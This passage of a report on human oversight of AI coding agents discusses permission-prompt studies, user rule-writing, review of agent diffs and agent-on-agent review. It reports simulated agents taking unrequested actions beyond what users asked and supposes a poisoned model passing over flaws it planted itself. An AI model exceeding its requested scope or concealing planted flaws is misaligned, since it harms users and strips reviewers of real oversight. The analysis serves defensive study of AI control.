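| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People given more information approved far fewer harmful requests but only slightly fewer harmless ones, so they were telling the two apart and not just refusing more often. The main snippet experiments could not check this. The benefit of arranging the facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, this arrangement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

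The volunteers had good reason to be alert, because they knew their job was to judge requests, half of the requests were harmful, and each volunteer made only 12 decisions. Reviewing 100 prompts at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes, and few developers would do that while waiting for an agent to finish its work.

Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised 18 actions by a simulated agent, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another left the decisions to an AI model, and a third wrote rules that always allowed, never allowed or required permission for actions such as spending money or deleting something.

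Participants who set rules for the agent chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Their agents carried out 148 of 245 unrequested actions (60%), and the participants had personally approved 133 of those 148. The group that judged every action blocked about 20 percentage points more, but about 40% of the unrequested actions still went ahead. Developers may know better what a command does, but they may also be more used to dismissing prompts.

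### Which snippet findings probably apply to agents

Nobody appears to have tested the earlier findings with coding agents, so what follows is inference.

Working code probably also reassures programmers when they review an agent's work, and the effect may be stronger. An agent often runs the tests itself and edits the code until they pass, so the programmer receives code that already appears to have been checked. A planted flaw that passes functional tests would survive this process.

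Whether reviewers know the particular flaw should matter as much in a diff as in a snippet. The large gap in detection between a well-known SQL injection and an unfamiliar missing check came from an experiment in which people reviewed code, which is closer to reading an agent's changes than to accepting a completion. File position is also more likely to matter, since an agent's change can span many files.

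Programmers may also be more critical when reviewing a diff than when accepting a snippet. But this helps only with the lines they read, and many respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they couldn't keep up. The available evidence can't show whether the closer scrutiny makes up for the lines left unread.

The acceptance rates from the laboratory study don't transfer to reviewing an agent's work. Developers in that study saw a few lines at a time in three short tasks, while the share of planted flaws that reviewers miss in a 2,000-line change depends partly on how much of it they read. The lower rate with the code completion tool is an especially poor guide, because people who give the whole task to an agent have less reason to copy code from web pages.

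Attackers also benefit from the volume of code that agents write. If a reviewer catches 90% of planted flaws and judges each one separately, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An agent could produce ten planted flaws in an afternoon, while a programmer accepting snippets might take weeks to encounter that many. However, a reviewer who found one strange flaw might recheck everything, which would lower the 65%.

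The snippet experiments offer almost no guidance on approving commands. Knowing about SQL injection doesn't help a developer judge a request to run an unfamiliar script. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules and an AI model make many of these decisions, so no programmer sees those requests.

Some teams also use one agent to review another's code. Ferris and Bonilla describe a woman without formal training in software engineering who built a healthcare platform this way and gave the agents no access to its production data. The reviewing agents used the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same flaws, and a poisoned model could presumably overlook flaws it had planted itself. The woman tested her checks by recreating failures. Even so, one automated audit stopped running without reporting any failure.
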